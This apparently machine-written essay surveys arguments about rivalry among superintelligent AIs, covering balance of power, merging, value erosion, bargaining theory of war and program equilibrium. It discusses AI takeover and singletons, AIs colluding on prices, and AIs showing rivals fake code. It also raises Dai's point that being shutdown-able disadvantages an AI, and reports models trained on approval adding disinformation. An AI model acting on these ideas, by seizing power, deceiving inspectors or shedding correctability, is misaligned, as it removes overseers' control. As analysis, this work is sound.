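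A toy world like this one can show that an arms race can push separate lineages towards similar behaviour without making their designs the same, but not how often that would happen among superintelligences. Each arms race followed a single line of descent, with the older warriors frozen, so there was no population of rivals adapting at once. Warriors could not trade or negotiate alliances, and they all had the same aim of surviving while the others crashed. The experiment is evidence about methods of fighting, and two AIs could come to fight in the same way while having quite different goals.

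### Copying and merging instead of trading

Several commenters on the transcript of Millidge's talk thought he had underrated how different AIs are from animals. One pointed out that an AI that gains more chips can run more copies of itself, which then go after more resources. The commenter called this "zombie dynamics" because each victory produces more attackers of the same kind. An AI that can do this has less need for partners.

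This weakens the argument from trade. *Welcome New Players* appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by specialising and trading with others. The principle compares trading with not trading, but doesn't consider taking the other party's resources by force. Suppose B turns its 30 units of energy into 30 units of goods, and A's copies could make 60 from the same energy. If trade with B is worth 10 to A and B's energy is worth 60, A does better by attacking whenever it would lose less than 50 in the attack. B's safety therefore depends on how much A expects to lose by attacking, including through C's response.

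A balance of power could also end without a war if the AIs merged. Millidge suggested that an AI with no interest in paperclips would not join a larger mind devoted to them. A commenter replied that the two could replace their aims with a compromise. If the smaller AI had 1 per cent of the bargaining power, the merged mind could give its aim a weight of 1 per cent, and both might gain by avoiding a conflict. In the earlier example, A, B and C could merge into one mind with their aims weighted 40, 30 and 30.

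Millidge takes this possibility seriously. He thinks empires have stayed limited because a pharaoh who sends out an army has to trust a general who may want to replace him. An AI could send a copy of itself instead and stay in constant contact with it, at least over short distances. Without the old difficulties of coordination, minds might combine into much larger ones, as single cells once combined into animals. He allows that joining the largest mind might eventually become more attractive than staying out. He also expects a singleton, once formed, to be permanent, as Bostrom suggested, and therefore thinks one becomes more likely as time passes. His main reservation is that parts of a very large mind might drift apart or start to reproduce independently, like cancer cells.

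*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls the picture of a single, titanic mind almost certainly wrong, and also appeals to the major transitions of evolution. Those transitions could support either a single mind or many, since an animal contains many cells but acts as one body. If AIs cooperate as well as Millidge hopes, they may have less reason to remain separate.

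Another objection is that AIs might cooperate only while it is useful to them. One commenter distinguished this from caring about a friend for the friend's own sake. People easily drop habits that are merely useful. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years and switched after a single suggestion. An AI that was friendly only because it benefited would turn on its allies soon after the benefit ended. This doesn't refute the coalition argument, which doesn't depend on rivals liking each other, but it means that loyalty would not protect the balance if one power briefly became strong enough to win.

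### Whether an AI trained alone would learn to cooperate

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, question whether the usual way of training AI prepares it for a world of rivals. They call the method solipsistic because it treats the world as if it does not react. In the standard mathematical model, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state is fixed, whatever policy the system follows. Once the system is in use, others notice its policy and change their own, which changes these probabilities. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in others' past behaviour, the faster they abandon that behaviour.

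In one scenario, set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, three competing AI services make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices to match the apparent demand. Although every system does exactly what its designers asked, hundreds of people cannot get a table at restaurants that are fully booked but partly empty.

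Trivedi and colleagues agree that competition sometimes produces cooperation without anyone designing for it, but only when agents deal repeatedly with partners they can identify, cheats can be punished, and selection has enough time to work before the damage builds up. They argue that AI often doesn't meet these conditions, since a developer can retrain a system or run it through a shell that hides who is responsible. A study of language-model agents did find that competition between groups led to cooperation, but it used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the right conditions built in.

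Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which AI pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level or divided up markets between them. They count these as bad outcomes, which they are for customers. But the studies also support the case for balance, because they show that competing AIs can find arrangements that suit them all without anyone telling them to. The AIs didn't need the customers' cooperation, and humans could be in the same position among superintelligences.

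Trivedi and colleagues regard even a single well-aligned system as a single point of failure, so their paper does not defend a singleton. Their main criticism is about training, and developers could respond by training systems among rivals that adapt. A superintelligence might also work out the value of cooperation by reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that reasoning would be enough, because the situation would have no precedent, predictions change the behaviour they predict, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to work through. These limits would hinder an AI planning to take over as well as one trying to cooperate.

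The objection is weaker when there are few powers. If four superintelligences dealt with one another every day, one that broke a promise would find it hard to conceal, and the other three could punish it. Millidge also considers a world of trillions of AIs, in which a cheat using borrowed identities could take what it wanted and disappear before anyone knew whom to punish.

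## The case that competition lasts and wears values away

On the third view, the competitors may lose whatever they were competing for even if no AI ever defeats the others. An AI that spends a tenth of its income on music, or on looking after humans, has that much less for factories and defences, and it must cut that spending to keep up with rivals that have no such commitments.

### From Bostrom to Hendrycks

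Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* described two ways this could happen among minds that run as software. Minds might save effort by handing more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that work well but aren't conscious, until no conscious mind remained. Or they might stay conscious but work all the time. Bostrom suggested that humour, art and play may have survived in humans partly because they show others that a person is clever. Software minds could prove their abilities with less effort, for example by letting a trusted inspector examine them, and a taste for play would then use up resources and bring no advantage.

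Scott Alexander made the argument famous in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches off his filter then earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others follow him until nobody makes a profit. Alexander thought the same thing happens whenever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they care about. Those who do so pull ahead, and the rest must copy them or go under, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead.

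He also listed four things that now hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits on what competitors can do, coordination, and the fact that firms and politicians often compete by giving people what they want. He feared that technology would weaken these restraints. For example, even the harshest employer has to let human workers sleep, but an employer of software minds might be able to edit out their need for rest.

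Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection acts on anything that competes and varies, including software. Companies try many versions of an AI, copy the ones that do well and drop the others. Hendrycks expects the surviving AIs to be selfish, meaning that they spread with little regard for humans, whether or not they intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and gives the example of an AI that helps people develop systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand. The paper counts this as selfish because humans lose some control, even if everyone involved welcomed the help.

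Selection doesn't always produce selfishness, though. Most dogs are friendly because people have spent thousands of years deciding which ones had puppies. As long as humans decide which AIs to copy, and can tell a helpful AI from one that only looks helpful, selection could favour helpfulness. The argument that selection produces selfishness is much stronger if AIs decide for themselves how many copies to run.

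Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points to the spread of farming as a precedent. Farming feeds more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change. But over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" when competition leads the world somewhere almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The farmers' descendants today are richer and live longer than nearly everyone who came before them.

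### How a 1 per cent advantage adds up

Suppose one lineage in a million has a trait that makes it grow 1 per cent more per generation than the others, where a generation is the time between one version of an AI and its successor. Each generation multiplies the ratio of the faster lineage to the rest by 1.01. After n generations, the faster lineage makes up half of the total when 1.01ⁿ reaches a million, which takes n = ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations.

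For the first 930 of those generations, the faster type makes up less than 1 per cent of the total, so an observer could easily dismiss it. It reaches half about 460 generations later, and 99 per cent about 460 after that. If AIs replaced themselves once a month, the 1,390 generations needed to reach half would take 116 years. At the human pace of about 25 years a generation, they would take nearly 35,000 years.

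The trait could be as simple as thrift. Suppose a lineage that reinvests everything grows by 10 per cent in a generation, and one that spends a tenth of that growth on other things grows by 9 per cent. The thrifty lineage gains about 0.9 per cent on the other each generation, and would go from a millionth of the total to half in about 1,510 generations.

The calculation assumes that the advantage never shrinks and that nobody intervenes. If the advantage shrinks as the type becomes common, as in Millidge's account of plankton, the type may level off well short of half. If the other lineages found and shut down 1 per cent of the fast growers in every generation, they would cancel the advantage, because 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1. Fairly light policing could therefore be enough, but it would have to continue for ever. It would be easiest while the type was rare, but nobody would have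 noticed the type by then.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

In a talk in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith complained that accounts like Alexander's conflate two problems with different solutions. One is the negative-sum race, which leaves every competitor worse off than some available alternative would. The fish farms are in such a race. All the farmers would prefer a lake where everyone runs a filter, so they share an interest in a rule requiring filters. Similarly, if two AIs in an arms race each spend 30 per cent of their income on weapons and are no safer than they would be at 5 per cent, both would gain from a treaty. So would AIs in a wasteful race to colonise space. Carlsmith is optimistic that agents could avoid many such races by coordinating, though he admits that this is hard to do in practice.

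Competition may also favour some values over others, even when nobody wastes anything. Coordination doesn't solve this problem, because the side with the advantage has no reason to give it up.

Carlsmith asks whether good values would be a handicap even for an AI that held them perfectly and was as capable as any rival. He sets aside two more familiar worries. The first is that, in the long run, human workers will be unable to compete with AIs at almost any job. But a person's values could still have influence through AIs that work for her, just as a parent who hires a security guard still decides whom the guard protects. The second is that it may be expensive to build an AI that reliably pursues the aims its owner chose.

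### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019, Paul Christiano named the optimistic answer the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that if an AI with bad aims could use some strategy to gain influence, people with a similar share of resources and help from their own AIs could use a matching strategy to gain about as much. If agents with good values start with 90 per cent of the world's resources, they should therefore end up with about 90 per cent of the influence.

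The term comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, if the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself, because an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with an AI that wants paperclips. Both need energy, factories and protection, so the utilitarian can copy everything its rival does until the very end, when one turns its resources into happy lives and the other into paperclips. But copying works in noughts and crosses because both players want the same thing, three in a row. AIs with different values have different goals, and Carlsmith lists several ways this could put good values at a disadvantage.

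Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or break promises, but a ruthless rival can do all three, and can also keep its word for as long as that benefits it.

The most competitive methods may be harmful in themselves. If the cheapest way to run a factory involved minds that suffered, an AI that cared about suffering would have to use a more expensive one. The same may be true of political systems. Liberal societies have done well over the past hundred years, but Carlsmith thinks that period covers only a small sample of possible political systems, and some of the others could be nastier and more competitive.

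An AI whose values require it to protect something fragile is easier to threaten than one whose values don't. Humans, for example, need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so a rival could threaten them to win concessions from the AI that looked after them.

Caution also puts an AI at a disadvantage. Checking whether each successor shares its values takes effort that a careless rival saves, and stopping to ask whether its plans are right takes time. If two equal rivals can each double their holdings every year, and one uses the first year to reflect instead, that one ends up with a third of the total rather than half. Carlsmith adds that it may be easier to persuade people of some values than others, though this could help good values as easily as hurt them.

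These handicaps matter only against rivals that lack them, and a rival may have scruples or fragile dependants of its own. Carlsmith admits that he is cheating a little by choosing whichever competitor would be hardest to beat. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over good ones, but it is much less clear that such values would appear.

### Agents that want only to grow

The hardest case is the power-maximiser, an agent that values growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith called such agents "locusts" during the talk, then regretted the word because it made them sound like pests. Most agents want resources for some other purpose, which limits how much they will burn to get more. A power-maximiser lacks this limit because it has no other use for resources.

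Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of fuel, and a race at full speed would burn 40 of them. If one AI wants to build parks and the other wants paperclips, each would get 30 by racing and 50 by sharing, so both would sign a treaty. An AI that wants to burn fuel as fast as possible would count the 40 as a gain, and no division of the 100 would persuade it to slow down. If the others held back, it would take more. Carlsmith compares dealing with such an AI to trying to cooperate with a leopard.

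Some power-maximisers might be easier to bargain with. One that wanted to hold as much as possible in the long run would dislike waste and might well prefer 50 units to 30. But it would reinvest all 50 while its neighbour spent resources on things like parks, so it would still outgrow the neighbour. Only a treaty that limited growth could prevent this, and a power-maximiser would have no reason to sign one.

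Nobody would have to build such an AI on purpose. Almost any goal requires money, computing power and security, and lineages that came to value these for their own sake might do slightly better than lineages that valued them only as a means to other goals. The charity in the earlier example of value drift changed in this way, and ended up existing mostly to raise funds.

### Competing now and spending later

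A patient AI could protect its values from much of this pressure. Knowing that spending on music today would leave it with less influence later, it can reinvest everything while the contest lasts, exactly as a power-maximiser would. Once its holdings are safe, it can spend them on what it cares about. Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman in 2012 and credits Christiano with developing it in 2013.

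The AI wouldn't have to give up everything in the meantime. If it started level with a rival and gave away a tenth of its wealth once, its share of the total would fall from 50 per cent to about 47 and stay there if both grew at the same rate. Only spending repeated in every generation would leave it further and further behind. It could, for instance, set aside land for humans at the start, provided the land didn't need ever more expensive protection.

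But the plan works only if the AI can eventually stop competing safely. If rivals can always attack, it will go on saving for ever. The plan also requires the AI to be willing to wait, possibly for a very long time.

It must also still want music when the time comes to spend. The AI that does the spending will be a distant successor of the one that made the plan, and making sure every successor in between keeps the same purpose takes effort. An AI that is content for its successors to have power, whatever they value, can skip that effort and try bolder designs. Competition might then favour lineages that tolerate drift in their values, but only up to a point, because a lineage that changed completely in every generation would not pass on even that tolerance. The likely result is a moderate level of care, under which values keep changing and competition keeps selecting among them.

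How much this matters depends on how much the checking slows growth. If it slows growth by 1 per cent a generation, careless lineages would take over in about 1,390 generations, as in the earlier calculation. If it slows growth by one part in a million, it would take nearly 14 million. Superintelligent AIs might find the checks easy, and checking might even give them a net advantage, since a disloyal successor could turn on the AI that built it. But the successors would be superintelligent too, so the task might get harder as fast as the AIs got better at it. Even if the AIs eventually solved the problem completely, many generations of competition might already have shaped the values they preserved.

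### Three conditions that could prevent it

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could instead coordinate closely enough to avoid those practices. Or, if defence were much easier than attack, each power could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. Assadi suggests, for example, that the Andaman islanders may have been able to keep foraging because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

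None of these conditions guarantees success. A world government could use its power badly, or collapse. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time the Earth has left to support life.

Anyone who thinks that competition would inevitably decide the future if all three conditions were missing can calculate a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

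If someone puts these at 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21 per cent. If she also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that humans go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AIs first, the figure falls to about 17 per cent. Leaving that risk aside, three equal probabilities would each have to be below about 22 per cent to bring the figure under 1 per cent. She would then have to be nearly 80 per cent confident that each safeguard would work even if the ones before it had failed.

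The word "inevitably" is the weak point of the argument. A world could lack all three safeguards and still keep much of what its inhabitants value for a very long time if selection is slow, or if an advantage shrinks as more competitors share it.

Modern life also seems to count against the argument. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear is generally safer, and competitors haven't replaced these countries. Assadi thinks this may be because technology changes too quickly for selection to catch up. By the time a better way of running a country could spread, it would no longer be the best-adapted one. If progress slowed, the same practices could stay advantageous for long enough to take over. Incomes are also far above subsistence now, so people have plenty to spend on things that don't help them compete. That surplus could disappear if growth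 reached a limit and populations kept rising.

### Models that compete for an audience

Experiments with today's language models can test whether selecting for success also changes other traits, which is one small part of the argument. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all 20, each with a different life story.

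The researchers trained the model on whichever version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what audience members had thought of each version. They then compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to look for dishonest or harmful content. They had instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

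With text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time, and Llama's campaign statements won 54.9 per cent of the time. Most kinds of harmful content also became more common.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after text feedback | Llama, before and after text feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
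| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, a trained model gave the death toll as 80, but the figure in the article was at least 78.

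The headline figures in El and Zou's summary look more dramatic because they are relative changes. For example, the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent appears as an increase of 188.6 per cent. The summary also pairs results from different training runs. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales comes from Llama trained without text feedback, while the accompanying 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The summary doesn't mention that Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training by either method.

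El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). This is good evidence that the models' new selling skills also worked on humans, but it doesn't show that dishonesty made the pitches persuasive.

Other results suggest that it often wasn't. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, an income and similar details but no life story. The models improved more at selling, with an average lead of 7.4 points under text feedback instead of 3.2. But misrepresentation rose less, by an average of 18 per cent across both training methods instead of 29. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. With the original audience, Qwen had hardly improved at selling but misrepresented products more often. So how much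 better the models got at winning didn't reliably match how much more dishonest they became.

The experiment therefore shows that training on approval alone can change traits that nobody was selecting for. It is much weaker evidence that competition wears values away over time, because it involved only one round of training and no succession of rivals. The simulated audience also couldn't look anything up, but real customers might punish a seller who invented details. Outside rules may also limit such training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company's system rejected the job, though they found no comparable block on sales or social media.

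### How bad it would be, and the danger in preventing it

Carlsmith is unsure how bad a world of power-maximisers would be. Such a world would probably contain a great deal of thought, because an AI competing with intelligent rivals would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and keep learning. That differs from the common picture of a mindless replicator covering the universe in copies of itself. If every mind that can model itself is conscious, which nobody knows, the world would also contain a great deal of consciousness. The rivals might also keep adapting to one another and become as varied as the species in an ecosystem.

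Carlsmith is less hopeful about other things that people value. Cooperation might survive where it was useful, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to be kind to the weak. He also questions the hope that beauty would survive because it is just good function, as in a gazelle, since he doesn't find missiles that beautiful. There would still be wars. He suggests that we might feel about such a world the way we feel about nature, which people already disagree about.

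After the talk, someone asked why competition should erode what people value when markets reward firms for supplying it. Carlsmith answered that markets supply what those with money want. One unconscious AI could make staples and another paperclips, and they could trade with each other in a thriving economy that has no conscious beings to enjoy it.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that unlimited competition would be terrible, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen. But the obvious remedies frighten him too. Some authority would have to forbid certain kinds of mind, or limit how fast AIs could reproduce, expand and arm themselves. It would have to act before dangerous AIs grew strong, which reminds him of the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. It would also have to watch its own departments and sub-agents for the same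 tendencies, since they too would compete for resources. And it would have to do all this without ending growth and learning.

An authority with that much power could be worse than the competition it prevented. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. With no rival states to fall behind, it could let its science and economy stagnate, and stagnation might help its rulers stay in power. Assadi thinks that coordination among separate powers may be more promising than a world government, though an agreement that could stop power-maximisers everywhere would itself be close to a singleton. Carlsmith still thinks that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least where power-maximisers are involved. He largely agreed when an audience member compared this to what liberal democracies already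 do with capitalism.

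## Whether rival AIs could make agreements that hold

Rival AIs could avoid arms races and wars by agreeing not to start them, but only if each could trust the others to keep their word. States have the same problem because no higher authority enforces their treaties. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a standard work in international relations, Fearon (1995) asks why states still fight when they know war is destructive. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand on an outcome similar to the one war would produce and avoid the destruction.

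Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. In general, if A's chance of winning is p and the losses from fighting are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. If A is stronger, it gets a better deal, but its strength does not by itself remove the range. Fearon therefore rejects the common explanation that states fight just because nothing stops them.

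### How a deal can fail

A deal is possible only if the smallest shares the two sides would accept add up to no more than 100% of what they are dividing. Several things can raise that total.

| Situation | A's minimum | B's minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that A would win 70% of the time | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A puts its own chance at 70%, B puts its own at 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| A wins 85% of the time if it strikes first, 55% if B does | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
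| A's chance will soon rise from 70% to 95% | 0.85 (later) | 0.2 (now) | 1.05 |
| A enjoys the fighting itself, by 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 1.05 |

The second row describes two AIs with secrets. B may have a weapon that A doesn't know about. B could announce it, but A would have little reason to believe the claim, since B would gain from making it even if it were false. A full demonstration might help A build a defence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current tests measure its abilities imprecisely. One side might even enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers.

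With a large first-strike advantage, as in the third row, even perfect information doesn't help. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back given the chance. Repeated dealings can't deter this betrayal, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused many wars, since the European powers of 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons. This argument would be weaker for AIs whose weapons changed every month.

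Shifts in power, shown in the fourth row, are a more common cause. Once A's chance of winning reaches 95 per cent, A can get 0.85 by fighting, so it will leave B at most 0.15. B can get 0.2 by fighting today. A would promise B a bigger share to prevent an attack, but it would have no reason to keep the promise after the shift. B therefore attacks, even though neither side has misunderstood anything. B may do so without expecting A to attack it later, because the peace terms it would have to accept by then are worse than what it can get by fighting now. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

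A could offer B the whole prize until power shifts. If A then took everything, waiting would benefit B only if the interim was worth more than a fifth of the total. An AI that plans for thousands of years would not accept a few months of holding the prize. A could also limit its own growth, and Fearon notes that rising states sometimes have a reason to do this. But A would have to give up the entire increase in its power to keep B's threat worth 0.2. If AI research speeds itself up, shifts of this size might happen within months, so rivals would need binding promises.

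Some prizes may also be hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which was the subject of the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian war of 1870. Fearon thinks the parties can usually get round this with payments or lotteries, and mentions Mafia families that drew lots for construction contracts. If A and B both wanted to be the only power in the world, they could hold a lottery that gave A a 70 per cent chance of winning. But the loser could still go to war afterwards, so they would also need a binding promise to accept the result.

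The problem in the last row has a different cause. Fearon assumes that both sides lose something by fighting. That may not be true of the fuel-burning power-maximiser described earlier, and better ways of making promises would not help with an AI that loses nothing by fighting.

### Reading a rival's program

An AI is a program, so a rival might be able to read it and check what it intends to do, which governments cannot do with each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out how this could change a game played only once. In one round of the earlier game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1.

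In another version of the game, each player hands in a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other. Both players hand in this one: "If the other program is identical to me, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat." The copies match, so they cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the remaining copy detects the difference and cheats. Neither player gains by switching, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. This kind of agreement doesn't need a second round, so it could in principle hold even when one betrayal would destroy the victim.

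Tennenholtz proved that similar programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure with everyone else working against it. In the war example, A and B could enforce any split between 0.6 and 0.8, but the theorem doesn't determine which. Mutual cheating also remains an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out. The proof covers only one player changing its program at a time, so among four AIs, two might still gain by changing theirs together.

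Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since one extra space in the text would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate with it. If its logic is sound, FairBot will never cooperate with a program that cheats it.

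It's less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of S, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate too, which makes S true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both FairBots therefore find a proof and cooperate. This works even if their designers used different programming languages.

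FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would cheat a program that always cheats. It still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally.

Searching for proofs can take an enormous amount of computing, so other researchers have tried having each program simulate its opponent. If both programs always do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that occasionally cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its opponent and responds in kind. If it skips the simulation 5 per cent of the time, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 steps on average. However, *Characterising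 Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation-based programs cannot reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

### Fake code and unwritten aims

All of these results assume that the code a player reads is the code that will run. A real AI could show its rival one program and run another, or disclose its code but hide the data it uses. Inspectors could watch the machine that runs the disclosed program, but they would also have to rule out a second data centre elsewhere.

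Even an honest AI might not be able to prove much about itself. FairBot is a few lines of code, whereas a large language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and the model's goals are not written in any one of them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) cites results showing that finding the best plan can be intractable even in simplified models of decision-making. Proving that an AI has no incentive to attack would involve solving similar problems and could be even harder.

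An AI might not have to make all of itself readable, though. Two rivals could put their weapons under the control of small, simple programs that both could check, while keeping the rest of their code private, much as two countries might allow inspectors into their missile silos but not into cabinet meetings. This would work only for weapons they could identify and separate from everything else. An AI's ability to break into computers, for example, comes partly from its general intelligence, which no simple program could control.

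### Building an enforcer together

Rival AIs that can't check each other might still be able to check a new AI that they build together. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an American AI and a Chinese AI jointly design a third, Consensus-1. Its first duty is to enforce the treaty between them, and this duty takes priority over any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Each side can follow the construction from the beginning, which is easier than searching a rival's finished system for hidden traps.

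An enforcer like this could solve the problem of the rising power. If A handed over its weapons while its chance of winning was still 70 per cent, B would have no reason to fear what A might do at 95 per cent. But each side would want the other to disarm first. They could hand over their weapons in a hundred small steps, so that an AI that stopped partway would be only one step ahead. This doesn't work if a small lead is enough to win a war.

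The rivals also need similar abilities. If A is much better than B at designing AIs, A could hide a flaw in the enforcer that B would never find, so B should refuse to take part. The risk is smaller in a close race. Even if the plan succeeds, the enforcer could amount to a singleton, in which case the agreement would keep the peace by ending the division of power.

### Merging two AIs into one

Rivals could go further and replace themselves with a single AI. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each has information the other lacks. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company then has to get its managers and staff to serve its interests. Dai suggests this might be much less of a problem for AIs, which could build a third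 AI to pursue their joint aim.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai also concludes that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans might be wrong to expect protection from those laws. Dai adds that an AI that its owners can shut down or alter might be unable to merge with one that nobody can, so this safety feature could put it at a disadvantage.

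The simplest joint aim is a weighted sum. If U_A and U_B are numbers that measure how good an outcome is for A and for B, the merged AI maximises

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where w is a number between 0 and 1. If w is 0.7, A's aims count for 70 per cent. This doesn't guarantee that A gets 70 per cent of the resources. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and each counts every extra item as equally good. A kilogram of steel then adds 0.7 to the total as paperclips but only 0.3 as staples, so the merged AI makes nothing but paperclips and B gets nothing. If each AI cares less about extra items the more it already has, the steel gets divided. With one common formula for such diminishing returns, the logarithm, the split is exactly 70 to 30. An AI whose wants never diminish should therefore ask for a guaranteed share and not just a weight.

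Andrew Critch proved in 2017 that when two parties have different beliefs, the best merged AI for both must give more weight over time to the party whose predictions come true, rather than keep the formula's weights fixed.

Suppose A and B merge as equals. A thinks a new reactor has a 90 per cent chance of working, and B thinks 30 per cent. If it works, the merged AI multiplies each side's weight by the chance that side gave to success. The ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.3, so A has 75 per cent of the weight and B has 25. If it fails, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.7, and B has 87.5 per cent. Before the test, each side expects about 69 per cent of the weight by its own estimate of the odds, so both prefer this arrangement to a fixed half each.

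But they can't both be right. If A's predictions beat B's by the same factor of three five times in a row, B's weight falls to about 0.4 per cent. B would have agreed to every step, but the merged AI would hardly pursue B's aims. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on the facts first or by setting a minimum weight, though with a minimum they would give up some of the gains both expected.

### The race to commit first

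Better ways to make binding promises are also better ways to make threats. In the original war example, suppose A can prove that it will go to war if it gets less than 0.79. B then does best to accept 0.21, since war would give it only 0.2. If B had committed first, it could have demanded 0.39 and left A with 0.61. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 1.18 and they fight a war that both could have foreseen.

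Kokotajlo described the commitment races problem in 2019. Whoever commits first gets the better deal, so an AI has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or learned much about its rivals. It might even avoid finding out what a rival has done, so that the rival's commitment cannot influence it. Greater intelligence may not help if the most damaging commitments come before an AI has had time to use it. Readable code could make the race worse, because it would let a rival verify a threat as easily as a promise.

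One defence is to reject unfair demands some of the time. Suppose B thinks A's fair share is 0.7, and A demands 0.79. If B tosses a coin and accepts only on heads, A gets 0.79 half the time and a war worth 0.6 to A the other half. That averages 0.695, so A would do better to ask for 0.7. B's policy removes the gain from greedy demands without making war certain. It works well if the two roughly agree about what is fair, but if each sincerely thinks its own fair share is larger than the other thinks it is, they will still fight some of the time.

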